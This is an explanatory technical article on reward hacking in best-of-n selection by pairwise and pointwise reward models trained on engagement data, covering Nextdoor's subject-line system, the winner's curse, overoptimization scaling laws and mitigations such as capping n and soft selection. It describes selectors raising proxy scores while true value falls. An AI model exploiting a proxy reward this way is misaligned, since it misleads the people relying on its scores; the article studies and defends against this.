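# Reward hacking and exposure bias when a pairwise reward model chooses among generated candidates using late or sparse engagement data

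## How a pairwise reward model chooses what users see

A pairwise reward model is a machine-learning model that reads two pieces of content together and predicts which is better. Companies use such models to choose among texts, called candidates, that another model, called the generator, has written. For example, a news site can ask a language model for five headlines for one article, or a social network can ask for several subject lines for one email, and the reward model then picks the one users see. The reward model learns from engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, reactions, session length or return visits.

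The reward model compares candidates in place of users because every extra candidate in a live test takes traffic, delays the decision and shows people weak versions. The model's choice is therefore a proxy reward. The true value is whatever the designer wants from the shown candidate, whether or not anyone measures it.

Reward hacking occurs when proxy reward rises because of features that leave true value unchanged or lower it. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the form that appears in training, where a language model learns to exploit spurious correlations in the reward model instead of learning the intended behaviour. A selector can have the same problem without any training of the generator. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, clicks on push notifications respond strongly to the names of pop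 idols and to specific numbers. A reward model that learns this from the click log will favour a candidate that includes an idol's name, even if the name has little to do with the video.

### One turn of the loop

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, built an early system of this kind. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes it in enough detail to follow the whole process. The company sends emails that each feature a single post, and for years it used the first few words of the post as the subject line. This kept the neighbour's wording, but whenever a post opened with a greeting, the subject line gave little idea of what the post was about.

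In the new system, ChatGPT was the generator, reading each post and writing a candidate subject line. The reward model then scored ChatGPT's line and the old rule-based line, and Nextdoor sent the one with the higher score. It stored the winner and reused it for every later email about the same post. An average post went out about 600 times, so one decision by the reward model set the subject line for about 600 emails. Nextdoor logged whether recipients clicked.

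Nextdoor then used the log to retrain the reward model. It kept two separate groups of users for this purpose, one that received only rule-based subject lines and one that received only ChatGPT's. Each day the company compared the reward model's predictions with the clicks from these groups, and it retrained the model on the new data if accuracy had fallen by more than 10%. The two groups are an important safeguard because they supplied clicks on both lines for a post, including the one the reward model would have rejected. A system that learns only from the lines it selects has no clicks on the rejected ones. Zeng and colleagues point out that the system never rescored a post after picking its subject line, so it could not revise its choice, and they propose daily rescoring as future work.

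Recommender systems, which choose posts, films or products for each user, have had the same feedback loop for much longer. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the loop into three stages: users produce data, the data train a model, and the model decides what users see next. An error at any stage passes to the next, and the loop can amplify it. Generated text complicates this because the items are new each time and have no engagement history.

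Later systems keep this loop but change parts of it. Kuaishou's generator writes notifications for a short video in several styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice, and its training pairs come from small live tests of rival notifications for the same video. Meta leaves the final choice to a live experiment. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) use a model trained on past experiments to help write and shortlist the advertising messages that the experiment then compares. One reason was that, in a test of 50 promotional emails, the message the model ranked highest finished 43rd by open rate. The model's top 30, however, contained five of the six messages that beat the best human-written one.

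### Turning comparisons into scores

When the labels are clicks, raw click rates mix the quality of the wording with the appeal of the subject. A dull headline on a sensational story can get more clicks than a good headline on a dull one. Bie and colleagues stopped predicting click rates directly because the author's popularity, the topic and the video's quality all distorted them. Two notifications for the same video share these influences, so comparing them isolates the wording much better.

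The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each candidate has a single number r, its score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one candidate beats the other. For a post x and candidates A and B:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.3, roughly what one round of rewriting gained in an offline test by Lee and colleagues, gives about 57%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so if the story's appeal adds the same amount α to both scores, α cancels in the subtraction and the probability does not change.

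Training starts from a set of N pairs in which one candidate, w, won and the other, l, lost. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if the loser does. Training therefore changes the parameters most when the model confidently disagrees with a label, which helps if the label is right and does harm if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build the reward model, in which engineers replace a language model's word-predicting output with a small layer that produces one number.

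The formula rests on assumptions that real preferences often violate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main ones: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), one number captures everything that matters about a candidate, the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two such numbers, and each comparison is independent of the others. Clicks from a mixed audience can easily violate the single-number assumption, since one group of readers may like jokes in a subject line while another ignores them.

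### Scoring one candidate or reading two

A standard Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs, but once trained it scores one candidate at a time, which makes it pointwise rather than pairwise. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes this ability to the independence assumption, under which preference depends only on the separate qualities of the two candidates, so each can have its own score. Engineers can then reject every candidate whose score falls below a fixed threshold.

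A strictly pairwise reward model takes both candidates as a single input. For Kuaishou's model, Bie and colleagues join two notifications into one text and feed it to BERT, a language model suited to classification, which returns the probability that the first notification has the higher click rate. The network can use details that matter only in comparison, such as the street where a burglary happened when only one candidate names it. However, its rankings can be inconsistent, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Its output can also change when the two candidates swap places, which is why Nextdoor shuffled the order of each pair in training. The output also doesn't show whether both candidates are bad.

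Nextdoor trained both pointwise and pairwise reward models. For the pointwise version, the team asked a language model whether a line was an excellent subject line for the post and used the log probability of "yes" as the score. For the pairwise version, the prompt contained two lines, labelled a and b, and the model answered with a letter. Zeng and colleagues present the Bradley-Terry formula alongside the pairwise version, but a network that reads both lines at once may not satisfy it.

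With suitable training, a pointwise model can also separate a headline's appeal from that of its story. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, fitted several models to headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. Their pointwise model includes a separate appeal term for each article, so the story's appeal does not count toward the headline's score. It identified the better headline in 87.4% of test pairs, compared with 85.5% for a classifier that reads both headlines together. Removing the story's influence is therefore not a sufficient reason to read candidates jointly.

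### Finding the winner among n candidates

Best-of-n, which Zeng and colleagues also call rejection sampling, means generating n candidates and using the one that the reward model selects. With a pointwise model, this means scoring all n candidates and keeping the highest. A pairwise model compares two candidates at a time, so the procedure also has to set which candidates are compared and in what order.

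The schedules with the fewest comparisons take n−1 for n candidates. In a knockout tournament, candidates meet in pairs and the loser of each match drops out until one remains. Each match removes exactly one candidate, so finding the winner takes n−1 matches. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a simpler method that also takes n−1 comparisons. It shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the current winner with each remaining candidate in turn. A full round robin, in which every candidate meets every other, takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons. For five candidates that is 10 matches instead of 4, and for fifty it is 1,225 instead of 49. The extra matches provide a complete ranking, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses them to compute chess-style ratings.

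A perfectly consistent judge always finds the best of n candidates in n−1 matches, but if the judge makes mistakes, the result also depends on how the matches are arranged. Suppose the best of eight candidates has an 85% chance of winning any single match. In a bracket it has to win three in a row, which happens about 61% of the time. If the current winner instead faces each newcomer in turn, the best candidate has to win seven matches when it starts first, which happens about 32% of the time, but only one when it enters last. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) acknowledges that a strong candidate can lose early to a difficult opponent, but reports that this rarely caused trouble in its experiments. Those experiments included mathematics problems with a correct answer, whereas subject lines have no correct answer and the differences between good ones can be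 small.

A reward model can judge most pairs correctly and still often miss the best candidate. On the Upworthy data, Jung and An's pointwise model was right on 87.4% of pairs but picked the headline with the highest click rate in only 47% of tests, which had a little over four headlines on average. Some of that gap arises because they measured pair accuracy on the most clearly separated pairs in each experiment. Picking the best headline often means telling close rivals apart, and which of those rivals records the highest click rate is partly due to chance. But a product needs its selector to pick the best headline, and pair accuracy overstates how well it does that.

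### What Nextdoor measured

Nextdoor turned to a reward model after ChatGPT alone had failed to increase clicks. In one early experiment, on a post about a petition in Papillion, Nebraska, the rule-based subject line copied the post's opening words and cut off before the petition's topic. ChatGPT wrote a complete line urging support for backyard chickens. Its line was more informative but read like an advertisement, and its click rate was 56% of the rule-based line's. Adding detailed instructions and worked examples to the prompt did not change the overall result.

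These experiments produced the training data. For each post, Nextdoor divided users into two groups and sent each group one of the two lines. ChatGPT's line won if its click rate was more than 1.10 times that of the rule-based line, and lost if it was less than 0.90 times. To reduce noise, the team dropped posts that fell in between and posts with fewer than 300 sends. They considered removing pairs of nearly identical lines but kept them because users might have responded to an emoji or a trailing ellipsis. About 50,000 pairs remained, and ChatGPT's line won 40% of them.

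Without training on clicks, the model behind ChatGPT chose the winning line 42.5% of the time, worse than chance. The team then trained "ada", the smallest version of GPT-3, in both formats. A larger version did no better.

| Passes over the training data | Pointwise accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.77% | 61.71% |
| 2 | 61.40% | 64.98% |
| 3 | 65.06% | 64.59% |
| 4 | 66.85% | 64.82% |

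The pairwise model learned faster and then levelled off, while the pointwise model was still improving when training stopped. Their best results differ by less than two points, and Zeng and colleagues give no margin of error, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two formats in general. It did decide which model Nextdoor used. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models for Social Networks*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) identify the pointwise model as the one in the deployed system. The system in the running example therefore learned from pairs but selected by individual scores.

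The reward model's accuracy of 66.85% may also be only about seven points better than that of always choosing the rule-based line, which would have been right about 60% of the time if the test pairs had the same mix of winners as the training pairs. The other figures that Zeng and colleagues report are consistent with that mix. The model chose the rule-based line most of the time. When it chose ChatGPT's line, it was right in 67% of cases, but it found only 37% of the cases in which ChatGPT's line was the true winner.

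Caution alone reversed the sign of the live results. The table shows the change in sessions (visits to the service) relative to rule-based subject lines.

| System | Change in sessions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes the line freely | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT extracts a phrase and the reward model decides whether to use it | +1% |

Weekly active users rose by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1% with the final system. About half of the recovery from −6.5% came from a better prompt that told ChatGPT to copy a phrase from the post verbatim. The other half came from the reward model, partly by filtering out some of ChatGPT's text. In the follow-up, the team also tried generated text in push notifications and invitation emails without a reward model to filter it. The best of three notification styles reached 94% of the usual open rate, and the rewritten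 invitations did not raise acceptances.

The team next gave the reward model more candidates to choose from, using the same prompt to have ChatGPT write up to five subject lines per post. The winner's reward score was 1.18 times that of a single line with two candidates, 1.29 with three, 1.36 with four and 1.42 with five. Zeng and colleagues noted that only a live test could show how much of this increase would reach users. In that test, choosing among more candidates brought no clear gain over the existing choice between two. They suggest that noise may be to blame, because the groups in this experiment did not share stored subject lines as they had in others. That caveat is fair, so the test cannot show that extra candidates were useless. But the offline ratios are only weak evidence that extra candidates help, since the same model both picked the winners and scored them.

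A last experiment tried to improve the generator itself. The team trained an ada model on the winning subject lines and used the reward model to compare its output with the rule-based line. The reward model preferred the trained generator's line in 84.29% of cases, compared with 44.58% for ordinary ChatGPT, but most of those preferred lines were copies of the rule-based line. Zeng and colleagues write that "72.11% out of these 84.29%" were identical to it, which is ambiguous. If 72.11% is a share of the preferred lines, copies made up about 61% of all cases, and the trained generator won with a new line in about 24%. If it is a share of all cases, copies made up about 86% of the preferred lines, and the trained generator won with a new line in about 12% of cases. Both results are well below ordinary ChatGPT's.

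The scoring rule probably contributed to this result. The team's stated measure counts how often a line's score at least equals the baseline's, so an identical line would count as preferred. The average reward score rose by only 0.4% over the ordinary generator. Zeng and colleagues blame a small training set in which rule-based lines won more often, and they kept ordinary ChatGPT in production. This was a mild case of a proxy measure improving while users stood to gain almost nothing, and the team caught it by reading the output.

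### Feedback that is missing, late or rare

"Exposure bias" has two meanings in writing about generated text. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used it for a fault in how language models learn to write. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words of a human text, so it is never exposed to its own output. When it is later used to generate text, it has to continue from its own words, and mistakes can accumulate.

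Chen and colleagues define exposure bias in recommender systems as the problem that users see only some of the items, so a missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or never saw it. They note that other researchers call one form of it "previous model bias", because the previous version of the system determined what the log contains. Formal definitions vary, and *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) separates two sources of the distortion: some items appear more often than others, and some appear beside unusually strong or weak rivals. From here on, "exposure bias" has the recommender sense, applied to candidates, and means the distortion that arises because only shown candidates receive feedback. For example, when a selector picks one subject line out of five, the log gains clicks only for that line.

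A related problem is off-policy data, which is training data from a generator or selector other than the one now in use. For example, Nextdoor trained its reward model on comparisons between rule-based lines and ChatGPT's lines, then used it in a best-of-5 test to choose among lines that all came from ChatGPT.

The feedback that does arrive can be sparse, because the outcome is so rare that most shown candidates carry no signal. In the Upworthy experiments that Jung and An used for training, the median click rate was 1.0%. At that rate, 300 sends, the minimum for a Nextdoor post, would yield about three clicks. Feedback can also be delayed until after the system has recorded the label. A click usually comes soon after the message, but a purchase or a return visit can take weeks, and a system that finalizes its labels after a day will record many of these as failures. Lee and colleagues reported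 only engagement and left out later conversions, which are noisier per message and slower to appear. Nextdoor's reward model likewise learned from clicks, while the company judged the whole system by sessions and weekly active users.

### Four diagnoses

A selector can raise the proxy reward without any visible benefit, as in Nextdoor's best-of-5 test, for several reasons. Researchers who study such selectors disagree about which cause is usually the main one and which fix to try first, though many accept more than one of the following explanations.

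- Too much selection: the more candidates a system generates, the more likely it is that the top score belongs to a candidate that the reward model overrates.
- The wrong training candidates: the reward model learned from what earlier systems chose to show, and its judgements become unreliable on candidates unlike those.
- Corrupted labels: clicks are so few, and later outcomes so slow, that the log often names the wrong winner.
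- The wrong target: engagement differs from what the designer wants, so even a perfect prediction of it would select the wrong candidate.

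## The view that picking the top score is the problem

Picking the top score from too many candidates can give a worse result even when the reward model is good on average. Suppose a reward model ranks most subject lines correctly but occasionally gives a poor one a very high score. If the generator writes one line per post, these mistakes rarely matter. If it writes a hundred and the system sends the top-scoring one, that line is more likely than an ordinary line to be a poor one with a mistakenly high score, because such scores help poor lines get picked. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this can happen even when the generator is frozen, and they attribute it to the winner's curse.

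### The winner's curse

The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, found the same effect wherever people choose the option with the highest estimated value, even if each estimate is right on average. In their illustration, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever takes that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

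Real candidates do differ in quality, so selection gains some true value along with some error. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the split for errors that follow a normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores among the candidates for one post, and let h² be the share of their variance that reflects true differences. Let κ(n) be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three draws, 1.16 for five and 1.77 for sixteen. On average:

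winner's score − average score = σκ(n)

true gain = h²σκ(n)

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ(n)

If half of the variance is real, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real too.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. The final instruction's score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on new ones by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These errors came from small samples and from reusing the same questions. A learned reward model also has errors that averaging more measurements would not remove.

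In Nextdoor's best-of-5 experiment, the winner's reward score was 1.42 times that of a single line. The formula gives a ratio of 1.41 for five random scores with a standard deviation equal to 35% of their mean, and its ratios for two, three and four candidates are also within 0.02 of Nextdoor's. Selection would therefore have produced almost the same rise in a score unrelated to clicks. Hu and Tang removed the average bias in their reported gains by rescoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in selection, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

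The winner's curse does not by itself make selection harmful. In the formula, the true gain is positive and grows with n, so users still get something better than a random candidate, though the improvement is smaller than the scores predict. True value falls as n rises only if the reward model is worse at the top of its score range than elsewhere.

### From a rare flaw to a falling curve

In the simplest case, the generator produces a flaw with probability q, and the reward model scores any flawed candidate above all those without the flaw. Picking the top score from n independent candidates then selects a flawed one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. If 1% of candidates have the flaw, this is 5% with five candidates, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. Yet only about 2% of random pairs contain a flawed candidate, so the flaw can lower the reward model's pair accuracy by at most two percentage points.

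The same reasoning extends to any pattern of errors. Khalaf and colleagues developed the method, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use it to study how true value changes with n. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the generator's possible candidates for that post that score lower. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates at rank u. A candidate at rank u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's rank has the probability density n·u^(n−1). Averaging Q over that density gives the average true value of what users see:

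V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du

With one candidate, the density is flat, and V(1) is the average over everything the generator writes. As n grows, the weight moves toward u = 1, and at n = 64 nearly half of it lies above rank 0.99. Pair accuracy covers all ranks, but selection with a large n depends almost entirely on the highest ones. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so recalibrating them without changing their order does not change V(n).

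As an example, let Q rise in a straight line from 0.3 at the lowest rank to 0.7 at rank 0.99, and let it be 0.2 in the top 1%. Splitting the integral at 0.99 gives:

V(n) = 0.2 + 0.99^n × [0.1 + 0.4n/(n + 1)]

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner comes from the top 1% | True value V(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.46 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.24 |

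The term in square brackets is the benefit of searching, most of which comes from the first few candidates. The factor 0.99^n is the chance that all n candidates avoid the flawed region, and it keeps shrinking as n grows. The proxy reward keeps rising, but true value peaks at eight candidates, and with more than 50 candidates, users would be better off with one picked at random.

The rarer the flaw, the more candidates it takes to do damage. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw in the top fraction δ of ranks can change V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of true value. The flaw has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so a selector that passes a test with 32 candidates may still fail with 1,000. The bound also limits how much this view can explain when n is small. In a best-of-5 selector, a flaw in the top 1% of ranks affects only about 5% of choices, and it would have to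 cover about the top 13% to affect half. A rare flaw is therefore unlikely to explain Nextdoor's flat result. More likely causes are a common flaw, a score that barely separates the candidates, or the noise that Nextdoor itself suspected.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true value changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which V(n) cannot have more turning points than Q. V is guaranteed a single peak only if Q has one, and a Q that rises, dips and rises again can make V do the same. A team that stops adding candidates at the first decline therefore finds the best n only in the single-peak case.

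The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent draws from one generator and that each has a definite rank. A pointwise reward model ranks them, apart from ties, but a noisy pairwise selector may not, because it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Engineers can score one pool of candidates with a pointwise model and calculate V(n) for every n up to the pool's size, but with an inconsistent pairwise model they have to run the tournament at each n and measure the winners.

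Ties can be common. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and about two-thirds of pairs were tied. Choosing the top score, with ties broken at random, captured 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. Selection could be this poor without any particular flaw in the highest scores, because much of the scores' overall accuracy came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers, which does not help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

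### Which kinds of error do harm

Gui and colleagues also ask what kind of error makes Q decline at the top. In their starting model, each score is the true value, which has an upper limit, plus an independent random error. Whether Q declines depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

For example, a good candidate with a true value of 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a bad one with a true value of 0 needs an error of 10. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is than the bad one to reach a given score under three error distributions, each with a scale of 1.

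| Error distribution | At a score of 5 | At a score of 10 | True value as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian) | 90 times | about 13,000 times | Keeps improving toward the maximum |
| Laplace | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy-tailed) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | Returns to the average of random choice |

With normal errors, a higher score is always stronger evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger above a certain score. With heavy-tailed errors, very large ones are common enough that an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-n ends up no better than choosing at random.

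True value can fall further if the errors are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. Most of the extreme scores then belong to bad candidates, and V(n) can end below the value of a random choice even though every error is normally distributed. This could plausibly happen with headlines, because a reward model may predict the click rate of a plain, accurate headline quite well and make much larger mistakes on sensational ones.

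Gui and colleagues ran simulations with up to 512 candidates, and the results matched these predictions. With the heaviest tails, true value rose and then fell at every correlation they tested between score and true value. A higher correlation weakened and shifted the fall but did not prevent it. With a t distribution close to normal, true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. When the errors were largest on bad candidates, best-of-n sometimes did worse than random choice, and one reward model that failed still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

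### The founding experiment and its successors

Researchers had often seen true value fall under heavy optimisation, but human ratings were too expensive for them to measure how it changed across the full range of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score counted as true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then selected answers with each proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

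They measured the amount of selection by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here the selected answers from the generator's usual output. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as d grows. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Best-of-n takes many candidates to reach the peak because d grows slowly with the number of candidates. Five candidates give d = 0.9, a thousand give 2.4 and sixty thousand give 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000 and found that its predictions were accurate.

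The two constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models were more robust to selection. More training pairs also helped: quadrupling the number of pairs gave a clear improvement, though training on the same pairs four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d.

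For reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model to train the generator, the curve was d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues said ordinary noise could not explain the decline, because if the proxy equals true value plus independent normal noise, true value keeps rising with the proxy, just more slowly. They attributed the decline mainly to selection favoring answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model could keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this account, a gap in the training data causes the flaw and selection exposes it. A team that accepts this explanation could reduce n,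 collect better training pairs, or both.

The experiment also leaves out two problems that a product would have. The gold model labelled every pair without error, and its score was defined as the true value. Gao and colleagues call the second omission the main limitation of their work, because human labels can differ from what people actually want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the law. In their theory, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

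√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further selection cannot add to the gain and may reduce it. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts. The gain at the best n followed √log M closely for all three proxy sizes. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's.

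The theory suggests that a team with more comparisons can search further, but only slightly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best n. A company without a measure of true value can't do this, and might choose an n past the peak.

### How often selection backfires

The gold-model experiments show that the decline can happen, but not how common it is among reward models in use. Gui and colleagues looked for it in public data covering 13 learned reward models and five kinds of task with checkable answers: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, programming and following precise instructions. Each prompt had 32 candidate answers. The team subtracted the average correctness of all 32 from that of the four highest-scoring answers, so a negative difference means that the top four were less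 correct on average than the full set.

The difference was negative in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming. Only one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at two candidates and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others did worse than random choice with only two candidates, so "too much selection" does not describe their failure well. At 32 candidates, they had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

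In a separate test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and to each problem in a set of school-level word problems, then scored them with four reward models. When they gave the models the question and the answer in the usual format, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any model as the number of candidates grew. When they gave the models only the answer, accuracy with one model, Tulu, peaked at four candidates and fell by 6 points at 256. The decline largely disappeared when the team put a placeholder where the question had been, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused it.

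These results are good evidence that the decline is not a general property of current reward models. They are less informative about headlines, because all of the tasks in the public data had answers that a program could check, and 32 candidates are too few to reveal a flaw in the top 1%. A reward model trained on clicks, unlike a mathematics grader, may also favour sensational wording.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled the errors directly in a robotics experiment, reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. At each step, they sampled between 1 and 75 possible movements, predicted the results in a physics simulator, and carried out the movement with the best combined score for safety and progress. They then introduced errors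 into the simulator: noise in the predicted positions of objects, and a simulated arm that responded too weakly or too strongly.

Across all 60 tasks, more candidates still helped. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut violations of the safety rules from 10.3% to 9.1%. But with a perfect simulator, safe completion reached 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%, so the simulator's errors prevented about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations.

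Some tasks got much worse with more candidates. When the robot had to hand over a soda can, it succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with 5 candidates but 1 of 10 with 75. The samples are small, and Khattar and colleagues chose these examples because they showed the effect strongly. Their count of individual decisions is more convincing. It covers chosen movements that the simulator predicted to be safe but that actually broke a safety rule, which no filter based on the simulator's own predictions could have removed. Using the same saved candidates each time, they found 95 such choices when the selector considered 5 candidates and 161 when it considered all 75.

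The noise in object positions was normal, and in the simple additive model normal noise would never make true value fall. But the scoring rule converts positions into a score using thresholds and contact with objects, so errors in the score may not be normal or independent of quality. The same may be true of reward models that learn from clicks, because nobody knows the distribution of their errors in advance.

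### Choosing n well, or choosing less greedily

The main reply to this view is that best-of-n works well if n is chosen well. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge a selector by its win rate, the chance that its choice is better than an ordinary candidate from the same generator. They prove that best-of-n with a well-tuned n comes close to the best win rate any method could achieve with the same reward model. Their bound on the loss also shows why n needs tuning, since one part of it grows in proportion to n × ε, up to a logarithmic factor, where ε is the share of typical pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

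Nextdoor's error rate was about 33% on its own test pairs, so with four candidates n × ε exceeds 1, the largest possible loss of win rate. The theory therefore gives no guarantee at that accuracy, but the bound is a worst case, so four candidates would not necessarily do harm. Win rate also counts a loss from a misleading headline that drives readers away the same as a loss from a slightly dull one, and a publisher would probably care more about average value. Earlier theoretical work on average value, which requires the generator to cover good answers well enough, found that best-of-n can do worse than more cautious methods.

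The most direct fix is to cap n, the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues divided each task's prompts into two halves. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers were worse than average. If so, they chose the n that gave the best results on that half, then tested that cap on the other half. For the six problem cases, accuracy was 9.2 percentage points higher than with the full 32 candidates. Over all 65 cases, the average gain was 0.85 points, since most needed no cap.

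Their audit predicted very well where a cap would help, but ordinary pair accuracy did almost as well, and the difference was within the margin of error. A team that already measures pair accuracy on candidates from its current generator may therefore learn little from the audit about which reward models to worry about. The audit is still useful for choosing n, because it examines the candidates that the selector would pick.

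Soft best-of-n keeps all n candidates but does not always take the top one. It chooses candidate i with a probability that depends on its score rᵢ:

P(i) = exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

If λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three subject lines score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the method chooses them 51%, 31% and 19% of the time with λ = 1, and 87%, 12% and 2% of the time with λ = 4. An overrated candidate is therefore no longer chosen every time.

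Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that was accurate except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a worse answer. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 candidates onward. In Gui and colleagues' data, a version based on ranks gained 9.2 points in the six problem cases, the same as the cap. Khattar and colleagues compared soft selection with taking the top score among 75 robot movements:

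| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft | Violations, top score | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

These gains are probably a little too high because the team tried four values of λ for each type of error and the table shows a favourable one from the same runs, which introduces a small winner's curse. Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. That helped in one group of tasks but made results worse in every group when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

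Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule: pick at random from the top fraction of candidates. Their bound for this rule does not get worse as n grows. In the worked example above, picking at random from the top eighth would give a true value of about 0.64 with any large number of candidates, slightly more than best-of-n achieves at its peak. If the top 1% had no flaw and Q kept rising to the end, the same rule would give 0.68, while best-of-n would approach 0.70. The rule would therefore lose at most about 0.02 in this example, although someone still has to choose the fraction.

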